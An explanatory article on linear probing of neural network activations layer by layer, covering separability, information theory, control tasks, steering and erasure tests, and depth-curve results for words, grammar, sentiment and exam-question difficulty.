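# Linear probes across the layers of a transformer: what rising or flat accuracy does and does not show

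## What a linear probe measures at one layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a frozen neural network. If the classifier can predict a label from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true, the activations must contain information correlated with that label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) credit three groups with introducing the method independently in 2016, two working on language and one on computer vision.

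Researchers usually fit a separate probe at every layer and plot accuracy on held-out examples against layer number. This depth curve often rises through the early layers and then levels off. The extent to which it shows where the network forms a concept depends on what accuracy at a single layer measures.

### Tokens, layers and the probe

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up one vector per token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things at every position. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens (in most current language models, only from earlier ones). A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is a small nonlinear network, then processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector:

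new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model common in this literature, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so a 50-token prompt gives 1,600 vectors to choose from. Many studies use the vector at the last token, the only one that can depend on the whole prompt. Others average the vectors over tokens. This choice affects the probe's result.

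Call the chosen vector h, with d numbers in it. The probe is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and p is the predicted probability that the example has the label. The points where w · h + b = 0 form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a line across a sheet of paper. The label the probe predicts depends only on which side of the hyperplane h falls.

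*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits the probe by choosing w and b to minimise the average logistic loss on the training examples plus a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖². Without the penalty, there is no finite best solution when a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, because scaling up its w and b always lowers the loss further. This problem is common with language models, where the training set is usually perfectly separable.

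### Two meanings of "linearly separable"

People use "linearly separable" for two different findings. In the strict geometric sense, some hyperplane separates every training example of one class from every training example of the other. In the looser sense, a hyperplane fitted on some examples also classifies new examples well. Strict separability is a fact about a finite set of points, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it provides almost no evidence about a network.

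A counting result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows why. Take n points in d dimensions, in general position (roughly, no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up). There are 2^n ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of these labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d) ]

If n is at most d + 1, the bracket contains every non-zero binomial coefficient and sums to 2^(n−1), so C equals 2^n and a hyperplane can separate every labelling. At n = 2(d + 1), the bracket contains half of the coefficients, so a hyperplane can separate exactly half of the labellings. In the plane, where d = 2, a line can separate all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six points.

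In a typical probing study, a researcher might run 2,000 prompts through a model with d = 4,096 and keep one vector per prompt. If the researcher labels each prompt by coin toss, some hyperplane will separate heads from tails without error at any layer where the vectors are in general position, because 2,000 is less than d + 1 = 4,097. The labels are unrelated to anything the network computes, so the probe's accuracy on new prompts with new tosses is 50% on average. Even with 8,194 prompts, half of all possible labellings would still be separable.

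Real activations are not always linearly separable. Two prompts that end in the same token can have identical last-token vectors before the first attention step, and no hyperplane can separate them if their labels differ. Gao and colleagues tested six datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 layer-dataset pairs. They treat this count as a diagnostic rather than proof of separability, because some of the fits did not converge. That seems to cast doubt mainly on the 16 failures, since any fit with zero training error already gives a separating hyperplane.

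The benchmark includes two 28-layer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B, whose held-out scores are useful to compare. The accuracy columns give the score at the layer that did best on validation data.

| Dataset in Gao and colleagues | Layers separable in training, of 28 | Held-out accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Held-out accuracy, Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 28 | 92.2% | 89.6% |
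| Cities | 26 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| STSA (sentiment) | 26 | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 26 | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| Common (claims) | 24 | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 22 | 81.5% | 80.7% |

The Cities and HateXplain training sets are linearly separable at the same number of layers, but probe accuracy on held-out examples differs by more than 20 points between them. Training separability is therefore almost no help in predicting how well a probe will do on new data, and a depth curve should show only held-out accuracy.

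Held-out accuracy depends on how the researcher fits the probe and which examples they hold out. On Common, using the same Qwen2.5-7B activations, Gao and colleagues got a best-layer accuracy of 65.6% with a preset penalty and 73.4% when they tuned the penalty strength, λ, on validation data. With a random split of CounterFact, the tuned probe beat a nonlinear competitor by 1.94 points on average. The lead shrank to 0.01 points when they kept all statements about each subject on the same side of the split.

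A confound, a feature of the data that varies with the label, is a more serious problem than either of these. If every harmful prompt in a dataset ends in a question mark and every harmless one in a full stop, a probe that detects question marks will score 100%, even on held-out prompts from the same dataset.

### Why a later layer cannot hold more information

Suppose probe accuracy rises from 70% at layer 5 to 90% at layer 20. If "layer" means all the token vectors together, layer 20 can't contain more information about the label than layer 5, because the network computes layer 20 from layer 5 alone. Anyone with the layer 5 vectors could run the layers in between and work out anything about the label that they could work out from layer 20.

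Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. Write I(T; R) for the mutual information between a label T and a representation R, that is, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, an early transformer language model. They assumed that BERT never gives two different inputs the same vectors. This is a mild assumption because the vectors are long lists of real numbers. If it holds, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. By the same reasoning, the raw text contains all the information that any layer contains.

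The vector at a single token can gain information about the label as depth increases, but only information that other positions already had. In "greed can blind love", an example from Pimentel and colleagues, the starting vector for "love" depends only on that word (and perhaps its place in the sentence), and attention then brings in information from the other words. A rising depth curve at the last token may show this transfer. It may also show that information already at the position has become easier for a linear classifier to read. The curve alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

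Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that an injective affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a constant, never send two points to one) leaves linear separability unchanged, because every hyperplane before the map has a matching one after it, with adjusted weights. For a fixed set of vectors, any improvement in linear separability therefore has to come from nonlinear steps, such as the activation functions inside the MLPs. Wei and colleagues point out that these steps can also undo an existing separation. The theorem concerns the best possible hyperplane. A probe with a penalty on its weights can still score differently after a linear map, because stretching the vectors along one direction lets the probe use that direction with a smaller weight, and so a smaller penalty.

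Pimentel and colleagues argued that if probing means estimating information, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and that the common preference for linear probes is a mistake. By this reasoning, plotting accuracy against depth is pointless. A perfect probe with access to a whole layer would be equally accurate at every depth as long as the network discarded nothing relevant, so the slope of an actual curve comes from the limits of the probe.

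Linear probes are still useful for studying how easily information can be extracted from a layer, even though they don't measure how much information is there. Ease of extraction matters because later layers also have to extract information with simple operations, so if a linear classifier can read a label, they may be able to read it too. Pimentel and colleagues suggest studying ease of extraction, but they acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had a rigorous definition of it, and linear probe accuracy is only a rough stand-in.

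Their experiments also show that a probe can score highly when most of the answer is available from the word alone, without its context. They estimated how much more information about parts of speech BERT's vectors contain than those of fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. By this estimate, BERT's vectors contained more in only five of eleven languages, and in English the gain was 4.4%. For grammatical relations between words, the English gain was 12%, the largest of any language.

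### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the spread of transformers, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a collection of news text. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45, which it kept wherever it occurred. If "table" got tag 17, every "table" in the training and test data had tag 17. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

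A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task, and it learned random tags almost as well as real ones. This is the main empirical argument for keeping probes linear, although the linear probe also learned much of the control task.

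Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers matters more for depth curves. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.2% at the first layer and 96.6% at the second, and earlier work had taken such gaps to mean that the first layer represents grammar better. But selectivity was 26.0 at the first layer and 31.4 at the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read near the input, and that probes there rely on it. A small fall in accuracy between two layers could then mean that the probe relies less on word identity, while grammatical information is as accessible as before, or more so. They also tested probes on an untrained network, with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. Accuracy was 96.3%, within a point of both trained layers, and selectivity was 20.6.

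In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal solver for a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since so much of knowing a language consists of it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) raised a more damaging objection in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. Assigning each word a random tag tests whether a probe memorises that word, but the probe might instead use the words next to it. They trained small probes with one hidden layer to identify a word's neighbours, out of a vocabulary of 8,282, from BERT's vector for that word alone. At layer 3, the probes identified the next word correctly 62.3% of the time. Their best accuracy was 51.2% for the previous word, at layer 2, and 24.2% for words two steps away, at layer 6. Before the first layer, accuracy on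 neighbouring words was between 6% and 12%.

So a probe that appears to detect syntax in the middle of a network may be computing it from a compressed copy of the adjacent words. High selectivity doesn't rule this out, and Kunz and Kuhlmann doubted that any existing baseline could as long as researchers don't understand what else the vectors encode.

Control tasks are still used, but their usefulness depends on how the labels are randomised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the control as random labels assigned to inputs. If each example is independently given one of two labels by coin toss, held-out accuracy on the control is 50% by construction, as in the example with 2,000 prompts, and subtracting it adds no information. The random labels need to depend on a feature that recurs in the test data, ideally the one the researcher suspects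 the probe is exploiting.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good example of a probing study with controls. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning will lead to the correct answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The study measures selectivity as the difference in AUROC between the real and control labels. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on, so those probes were using more than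 position. It averaged 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Decodable and used

A probe can pass every control and still decode information that the network does not use. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) repeats the now-standard warning that a feature may be easy to decode yet play no active role in the output. This is likely in a transformer because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a trace of the input's style or topic persists until a later layer cancels it, whether or not anything downstream depends on it.

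Researchers test whether the network uses a direction by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h during generation, so that h becomes h + αv. Erasure removes a direction v, scaled to length 1, by replacing h with h − (v · h)v, so that the activations no longer vary along v. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the form of the test that Elazar and colleagues introduced, in which a probe supplies the direction and the drop in the model's performance after removal measures how much the model relied on it.

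Gao and colleagues report that steering reached its target in 100% of cases, in all eight settings they tried. However, the target was for the probe itself to output a probability of at least 0.9999 or at most 0.0001. Moving h a distance α along the probe's direction changes the quantity inside σ by exactly α‖w‖, so a large enough α always reaches such a target. Their evaluation of the generated text is more informative. A language model acting as a blind judge rated how strongly movie-related text expressed the intended sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10, and steering raised the average from 1.74 to 2.88. Steering did change the model's behaviour, but much less than the 100% success rate suggests.

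*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an experiment in which a linear readout recovered the truth with a score of 1.000. Yet under small doses of steering, one trained model still gave truthful answers in 0 of 1,000 episodes per condition in a "rival" context. Its rate was also zero before steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase.

When a probe is accurate but steering has little effect, the steering may be too weak, or the direction may be wrong even though the network does use the information. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes treating this result as evidence that the probe picked up a confound in the dataset, which seems premature. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared directions from probe weights with contrastive ones in a three-way classification of the errors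 of medical language models. The two kinds of direction differed but classified about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, where guessing gives about a third. This follows from the geometry above. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many hyperplanes fit the same labels, and accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the mismatch for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and again by their causal effect on the model. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. Removing equally large sets of features that mattered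 only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, and removing random features flipped it 1% of the time. So the probe relied on some of the features that the model used, but its weights didn't show which ones.

Erasing the single direction that a probe found can also mislead, because it does not delete the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that a new probe trained on the altered activations can read the information from other directions. If the model still performs well after the deletion, it may be using what remains. The solution is to refit the probe after each deletion and, if it still succeeds, to erase a whole subspace. When the researchers did this, they found that the models did depend on the information. In every pretrained model they ran, the layer with the best probe accuracy was also different from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. This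 is evidence against treating the peak of a depth curve as the place where a model uses a concept.

A plot of probe accuracy by layer leaves three questions open, and they apply to every probing result. What else in the data varies with the label? How did the researchers combine the vectors of many tokens into one? Does changing the activations along the probe's direction change what the model does?

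## How accuracy changes with depth for words, grammar and sentiment

Probe accuracy rises with depth for some properties, falls for others and stays level for a few. The expectation that it will rise comes from the first experiments with linear probes, which used image classifiers.

### The steady rise in image classifiers

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied three convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters over it. One was a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and the other two, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, sort photographs into 1,000 classes. At each layer, the probes had to predict the same classes that the network outputs.

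In ResNet-50, the probe's error on validation images was 99% at the input, 94% after the first of 16 blocks, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one point. The improvement was similarly smooth in Inception v3. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising, since the training objective does not require each layer to improve on the one before.

The later ResNet probes had an advantage because they received more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each filter's responses over the image, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. The largest single drop in error, from 51% to 41%, came at the block where the count doubled from 1,024 to 2,048. But the two earlier doublings made almost no difference, so probe size probably explains little of the improvement with depth.

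Probe accuracy can also rise with depth in an untrained network. When the digit network still had random weights, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This is consistent with the theorem by Wei and colleagues that only nonlinear steps can make a fixed set of vectors more linearly separable.

In Alain and Bengio's explanation for trained networks, the last step of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the layer below it to make the classes linearly separable. They treat any separability in earlier layers as a by-product.

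*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) probed a pretrained image model before and after finetuning, which is further training on the data of interest. When that data differed a lot from the pretraining data, probe accuracy peaked at intermediate layers before finetuning but rose all the way to the final layers afterward.

### What the last layer of a language model separates

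A language model also ends in a linear classifier, but its classes are tokens. If h is the final vector at some position and u_k is the output vector for token k, the model's prediction is

p(next token = k) = exp(u_k · h) / Σ_j exp(u_j · h)

Training pushes the final vector h to separate contexts by which token comes next, but doesn't directly reward separating positive reviews from negative ones. After both "The acting was superb and the" and "The acting was dreadful and the", the next word is probably a noun such as "script", so giving the two openings similar final vectors adds little to the loss. After "Overall, the film was", sentiment strongly affects the next word, so the final vector should reflect it.

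So Alain and Bengio's explanation predicts that accuracy will rise to the last layer only for properties that help to predict the next token, and only at positions where they help. Accuracy may also decline near the end, because a vector in the last layer is used only to predict a token at its own position. Attention steps in later layers can carry information from a middle-layer vector to other positions, but no attention step follows the last layer.

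### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured how probe accuracy changes with depth for a word's lemma and its inflection. The lemma is the dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share, and the inflection is the grammatical form, which "walked" and "jumped" share. They tested 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, including both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of several. The sentences came from annotated corpora in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. When a model split a word into several tokens, Li and Subramani used the last token's vector.

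They trained three kinds of probe. The linear one was a ridge regression with the solution

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X holds the activations for one word, and the matching row of Y has a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The penalty λ was 0.01. For a new word, the probe picks the label with the highest score. The second probe was an MLP with 64 hidden units. The third was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It was used only for inflection because the thousands of possible lemmas would have required too much computation.

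With the linear probe, lemma accuracy began at 80–100% and declined with depth. In English, it fell most in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from about 90% to 30%, and comparatively little in Pythia-6.9B. It fell from 95% to 25% in Turkish, but only to 60–80% in Russian. Inflection accuracy stayed at 90–100% at every layer in most languages and at 85–92% in Turkish. Instruction tuning and model size did not change the overall pattern.

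Part of the fall in lemma accuracy may come from the residual stream, since a word's starting vector is one term in a sum to which every layer adds. A shift from representing the current word to predicting the next one can't fully explain the fall, because it also occurs in DeBERTa, which processes the whole sentence in both directions.

Li and Subramani also conclude that lemma information becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth, but their evidence for this is inconsistent. In one part of the paper, the MLP probes predict lemmas more accurately than the linear ones. In the comparison across languages, the MLP probes score 20 to 50 points lower, with the largest deficit in the early layers. The low scores may reflect the probe's limits, because an MLP with 64 hidden units has to distinguish thousands of lemmas using only 64 numbers. The decline in linear accuracy is well supported, but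 it's unclear how much of the lost accuracy a better nonlinear probe could recover.

The choice of probe also changed how accuracy on inflection varied with depth. On the same activations, the linear and MLP probes gave flat curves near the ceiling, while the random forest's accuracy ranged from 65% to 90% and declined with depth.

Li and Subramani also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task. Selectivity was 0.4–0.6 for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lemmas. The design nearly guarantees the lemma result, because finding a word's lemma and finding its random label both require identifying the word and retrieving what goes with it. The result therefore gives little support to their conclusion that lemma retrieval relies entirely on memorisation. The inflection result is more informative, because a probe can apply what it learns about regular endings to other words, which it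 can't do with random labels.

A flat curve for inflection is weak evidence that the model works out grammar from context. A probe can score well in the first layers because the form of a word like "walked" mostly determines its inflection. Words like "walk" are a better test, since they can be an infinitive or a present-tense verb depending on the sentence. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not examine such cases separately. If accuracy on those words rose with depth, an average over all words could easily hide the rise.

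### Surface first, syntax next, meaning later?

The older account of depth comes mainly from studies of BERT. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that the regions responsible for different tasks appear in the order of a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, sentence structure, names of people and places, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reported roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. But the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model, and a closer look at parts of speech made the order appear less neat.

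Researchers often summarize this as three stages, with surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. Li and Subramani's results support the first stage, since word identity is easiest to read near the input. They don't support a separate syntactic stage, because inflection is about equally readable at every layer. Neither of their tasks tests meaning, so the results are not evidence for or against a late stage for it. The curves also don't show whether a model with more accurate grammar probes handles grammar better.

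The order of tasks in BERT may partly reflect how much context each one needs. Pimentel and colleagues found that a word alone is often enough to identify its part of speech. Working out who "she" refers to requires information from elsewhere in the text, which attention has to bring in first. We would therefore expect that task to peak later even if the network had no dedicated stage for meaning.

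### Shapes of the depth curve

For properties of whole texts, accuracy changes with depth in other ways. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, probed four diffusion language models for the sentiment of film reviews. These models start from corrupted text, often with tokens masked out, and restore all positions in parallel over many steps. MDLM and SEDD have 124 million parameters each, Dream has 7 billion and LLaDA has 8 billion. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared all the layers of several language models on a broader benchmark of 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks.

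| Shape | Property and network | Accuracy or score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady rise | Image class, ResNet-50 | 1% at the input, 23% after block 8, 69% after block 16 |
| Fall | Lemma, DeBERTa-v3-Large | From about 90% to about 30% |
| Flat | Inflection, most models | 90–100% at every layer |
| Early rise, then plateau | Sentiment, Dream | 88.5% at layer 0, 97.6% at layer 13, 98.0% at layer 27 |
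| Dip, then rise | Sentiment, SEDD | 81.5% at layer 0, 77.8% at layer 4, 83.2% at layer 11 |
| Peak in the middle | 32 text tasks, several language models | Best layer 2 to 16 points above the last, on average |

The sentiment curves start high, at 86–89% accuracy for the two large models at layer 0. Layer 0 appears to be the first layer's output, because the layers of a 12-layer model are numbered 0 to 11. Zhou and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens. At such an early layer, this average mostly reflects which words the review contains, and words like "superb" and "dreadful" are enough to classify most film reviews.

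After the rise, sentiment accuracy barely changes. In Dream, it stays between 97.6% and 98.2% from layer 13 to the last layer. Accuracy can stay flat like this simply because later layers add to the residual stream without cancelling the information already there.

SEDD's dip is harder to explain. Accuracy falls to 77–79% over layers 1 to 5 and doesn't pass its starting value until layer 8. MDLM has the same architecture and training data but a different training objective, and its curve doesn't dip. Zhou and colleagues suggest that SEDD's objective initially disrupts the linear separability of the input vectors, and that later layers rebuild it. But the difference could also be due to chance variation between training runs, because the comparison includes only one model per objective.

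They ran a similar test for the topic of news articles, and accuracy peaked later than it did for sentiment in the three models they list. In LLaDA, for example, topic accuracy was highest at layer 28 and sentiment accuracy at layer 23. They attribute the later peak to topic being a property of many tokens at once. The later peak doesn't fit well with the idea that surface features appear in earlier layers, since vocabulary indicates the topic of a news article at least as readily as the sentiment of a review.

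### Why middle layers sometimes do best

Skean and colleagues found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, often at around half depth. They explain this by compression. For the token vectors of one prompt, stacked as the rows of a matrix Z, they compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ and divide each by their sum to get shares p_i. The entropy is then

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the variation among the tokens. In Pythia, it dips sharply in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model discarding noise and keeping what matters. They report that entropy and related measures correlate with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. This is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that peak or dip in the middle layers will tend to correlate.

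A linear probe can also stay accurate when entropy is low. In Pythia-6.9B, Li and Subramani needed 1,952 directions to cover 90% of the variance in the first layer, but only one in the middle layer. Inflection accuracy still stayed above 90%, because a linear probe can use directions that contribute very little variance. A single very large component can make entropy collapse even if all the finer distinctions remain.

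Skean and colleagues tested image transformers to find out whether the peak depends on the training objective. Four models that don't predict image patches in sequence (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE) improved up to the last layer, while AIM, which predicts the next patch, peaked in the middle. They conclude that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element from the ones before it, produces the peak.

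Autoregressive training can't be the only reason intermediate layers do better. Skean and colleagues report that they do better in every language architecture tested, including BERT, which isn't autoregressive. Odonnat and colleagues also found intermediate peaks in non-autoregressive image models, most clearly on a dataset of quick drawings. When they trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse. Skean and colleagues used only ImageNet photographs in their image comparison. How closely the probed data resemble the training data seems to matter at least as much as whether the model is autoregressive.

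The size of the peak varies a lot between studies. For sentiment in the diffusion models, the best layer was at most 0.3 points above the last. Odonnat and colleagues compared the residual stream at 60% depth with the final layer on 24 classification tasks, using nine recent language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The difference ranged from −1.1 to +1.3 points. Skean and colleagues found gains of up to 16 points, but they used different models and a mix of tasks that included clustering and reranking, so their results aren't a good guide to how much a linear probe will gain on a classification task.

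### Reading from different points inside a layer

A depth curve usually has one point per layer, taken from the residual stream after both attention and the MLP. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points in each layer, including the attention output, the hidden units of the MLP and the normalisation steps. Normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size and multiplies each number in it by a learned weight. These models normalise twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP.

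The best place to read from was usually the second normalisation step. At 60% depth, accuracy there was 2.0 to 3.5 points higher than at the final residual stream in all nine language models. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 57.6% at the final residual stream, 58.3% at the residual stream at 60% depth and 61.1% at the second normalisation step in the same layer. Choosing the best layer of the residual stream achieved, on average, 39.3% of the improvement available from the best combination of layer and reading point, while using the second normalisation step at a fixed depth of 60% achieved 86.0%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the location after seeing the test results.

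The normalisation step adds no information about the label, so it must make the information easier to extract with a linear probe. One plausible reason is that Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors over tokens. Without rescaling, a few very large vectors can dominate the average.

A difference in accuracy of a point or two between layers may be weak evidence of where a concept forms, because moving the probe by one operation within a layer can change accuracy by more than that. Accuracy measured at the normalisation steps can also peak at a different depth from accuracy measured in the residual stream, even for the same model and task.

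### Gain is more informative than the peak

The accuracy at the best layer, a common summary of a depth curve, includes everything that was already readable at layer 0, so it is a poor measure of what the network added. If acc(ℓ) is held-out accuracy at layer ℓ, the gain of that layer is acc(ℓ) − acc(ℓ − 1). Summing the gains from layer 1 to layer ℓ gives acc(ℓ) − acc(0), the total gain over layer 0. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (2022), Kunz and Kuhlmann argued for measuring gains between layers instead of looking for the layer with the highest score.

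The sentiment results from Zhou and colleagues show how much difference this makes. The last column gives the share of layer 0's errors that the best layer removes.

| Model | Layers | Layer 0 | Best layer | Gain over layer 0 | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDLM | 12 | 80.9% | 84.7% (layer 8) | 3.8 points | 20% |
| SEDD | 12 | 81.5% | 83.2% (layer 11) | 1.7 points | 9% |
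| Dream | 28 | 88.5% | 98.2% (layer 17) | 9.7 points | 84% |
| LLaDA | 32 | 86.4% | 98.1% (layer 23) | 11.7 points | 86% |

SEDD, a small model, peaks at 83.2%, so its 11 layers after layer 0 add less than two points. In the large models, the later layers remove most of the errors that remain at layer 0. It is useful to report the share of errors removed as well as the gain in points, because a model that starts at 88.5% can gain at most 11.5 points.

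Gains also show more clearly than peaks where accuracy changes. Among the layers that Zhou and colleagues list, accuracy rises fastest between layers 4 and 8 in both models, by about 1.1 points per layer in Dream and 0.8 in LLaDA. The peaks, at layer 17 in Dream and layer 23 in LLaDA, are weak evidence that the models process sentiment at different depths, because the exact position of the peak is mostly noise. Dream's best layer is only 0.2 points above its last, and with 2,000 reviews the sampling error of an accuracy near 98% is about 0.3 points. Comparing layers on the same reviews reduces that error somewhat, but probably not enough to single out layer 17.

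Zhou and colleagues masked half the tokens in each review, and diffusion models are designed to fill in masked tokens. Some of the gain over layer 0 could therefore come from guessing the hidden words, which would restore clues from vocabulary without requiring a deeper representation of the reviewer's opinion. They also ran each review through the model with three different random masks, and they don't mention keeping all three versions on the same side of the training and test split. If versions of one review ended up on both sides, training on one version could have raised the probe's accuracy on another.

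Comparing the gain with that of an untrained network also helps, because random weights alone produced a steep improvement in Alain and Bengio's digit network. A gain that also appears with random weights isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

Rising probe accuracy doesn't reliably show where an intervention will work best. Zhou and colleagues steered MDLM's sentiment at different groups of three layers and measured how far the share of positive texts moved. Layers 5 to 7, where probe accuracy was still rising, gave the largest effect, at 74.2 points. Layers 9 to 11 gave 59.8 points, although probe accuracy was higher there. In SEDD, accuracy also rose through layers 5 to 7, but steering those layers moved the share by 38.8 points, compared with 90.8 points at layers 8 to 10.

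## The plateau in probes for the cognitive level of exam questions

Sentiment accuracy in the larger diffusion models rose early and then barely changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) found a similar curve for a more abstract property, the kind of thinking an exam question demands. They used Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions into six levels: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. For example, "What is a stack?" is a Remember question, and "Design a booking system for a clinic" is a Create question.

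### An early rise and a long plateau

The dataset has 1,128 questions, 188 for each level, from two sources. One is a collection of queries from computer science students. The other is a set of multiple-choice questions that Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues took from open textbooks for *EduQG* (2022). Both came with level labels.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli ran the questions through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on another model's outputs. At every layer, they fitted a six-way logistic regression to the last token's vector. They trained each probe on five sixths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating the split so that every question was tested once.

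After the first layer, probe accuracy is already well above the 16.7% that guessing would give. It climbs to about 90% and then stays roughly level to the end of the network. Raimondi and Gabbrielli define the onset layer as the first with at least 90% accuracy. This is layer 2 of 36 in Qwen, layer 4 of 32 in both Llama and DeepSeek, and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma.

The differences between these onsets may not mean much. Raimondi and Gabbrielli describe all four models as near the ceiling by layer 5, so Gemma's accuracy probably stays just below the threshold for several layers. With 1,128 questions, the sampling error of an accuracy near 90% is about 0.9 points, which could move the onset by several layers.

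They conclude that the models estimate a question's cognitive level early, and that later layers preserve this estimate instead of recomputing it. They also argue that later layers push the levels further apart.

### How much the wording gives away

Questions at each level tend to use characteristic verbs, such as "define" for Remember, "justify" for Evaluate and "design" for Create. Raimondi and Gabbrielli recognise this as a possible confound. *Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* (2025) reports that a text classifier reached about 80% accuracy on a separate set of exam questions. The classifier's most indicative words included "what" and "who" for the lowest level, "compare" for analysis and "why" for evaluation.

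Some of the labels may even depend on keywords. *Dataset of Computer Science Course Queries from Students* (Uz Zaman, Islam and colleagues, 2024) includes a file of Bloom's taxonomy keywords used to evaluate the student queries. If a keyword determined a question's label, a probe that detected the keyword would predict the label correctly without representing anything about cognitive difficulty.

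As a lexical baseline, Raimondi and Gabbrielli trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF vectors. Each vector has one number per vocabulary word, which is higher the more often the word appears in the question and lower the more questions contain it. The regression scored 73%, and a classifier trained on sentence embeddings scored 62%. Raimondi and Gabbrielli interpret the probes' lead of about 17 points over TF-IDF as evidence that the activations encode more than surface wording.

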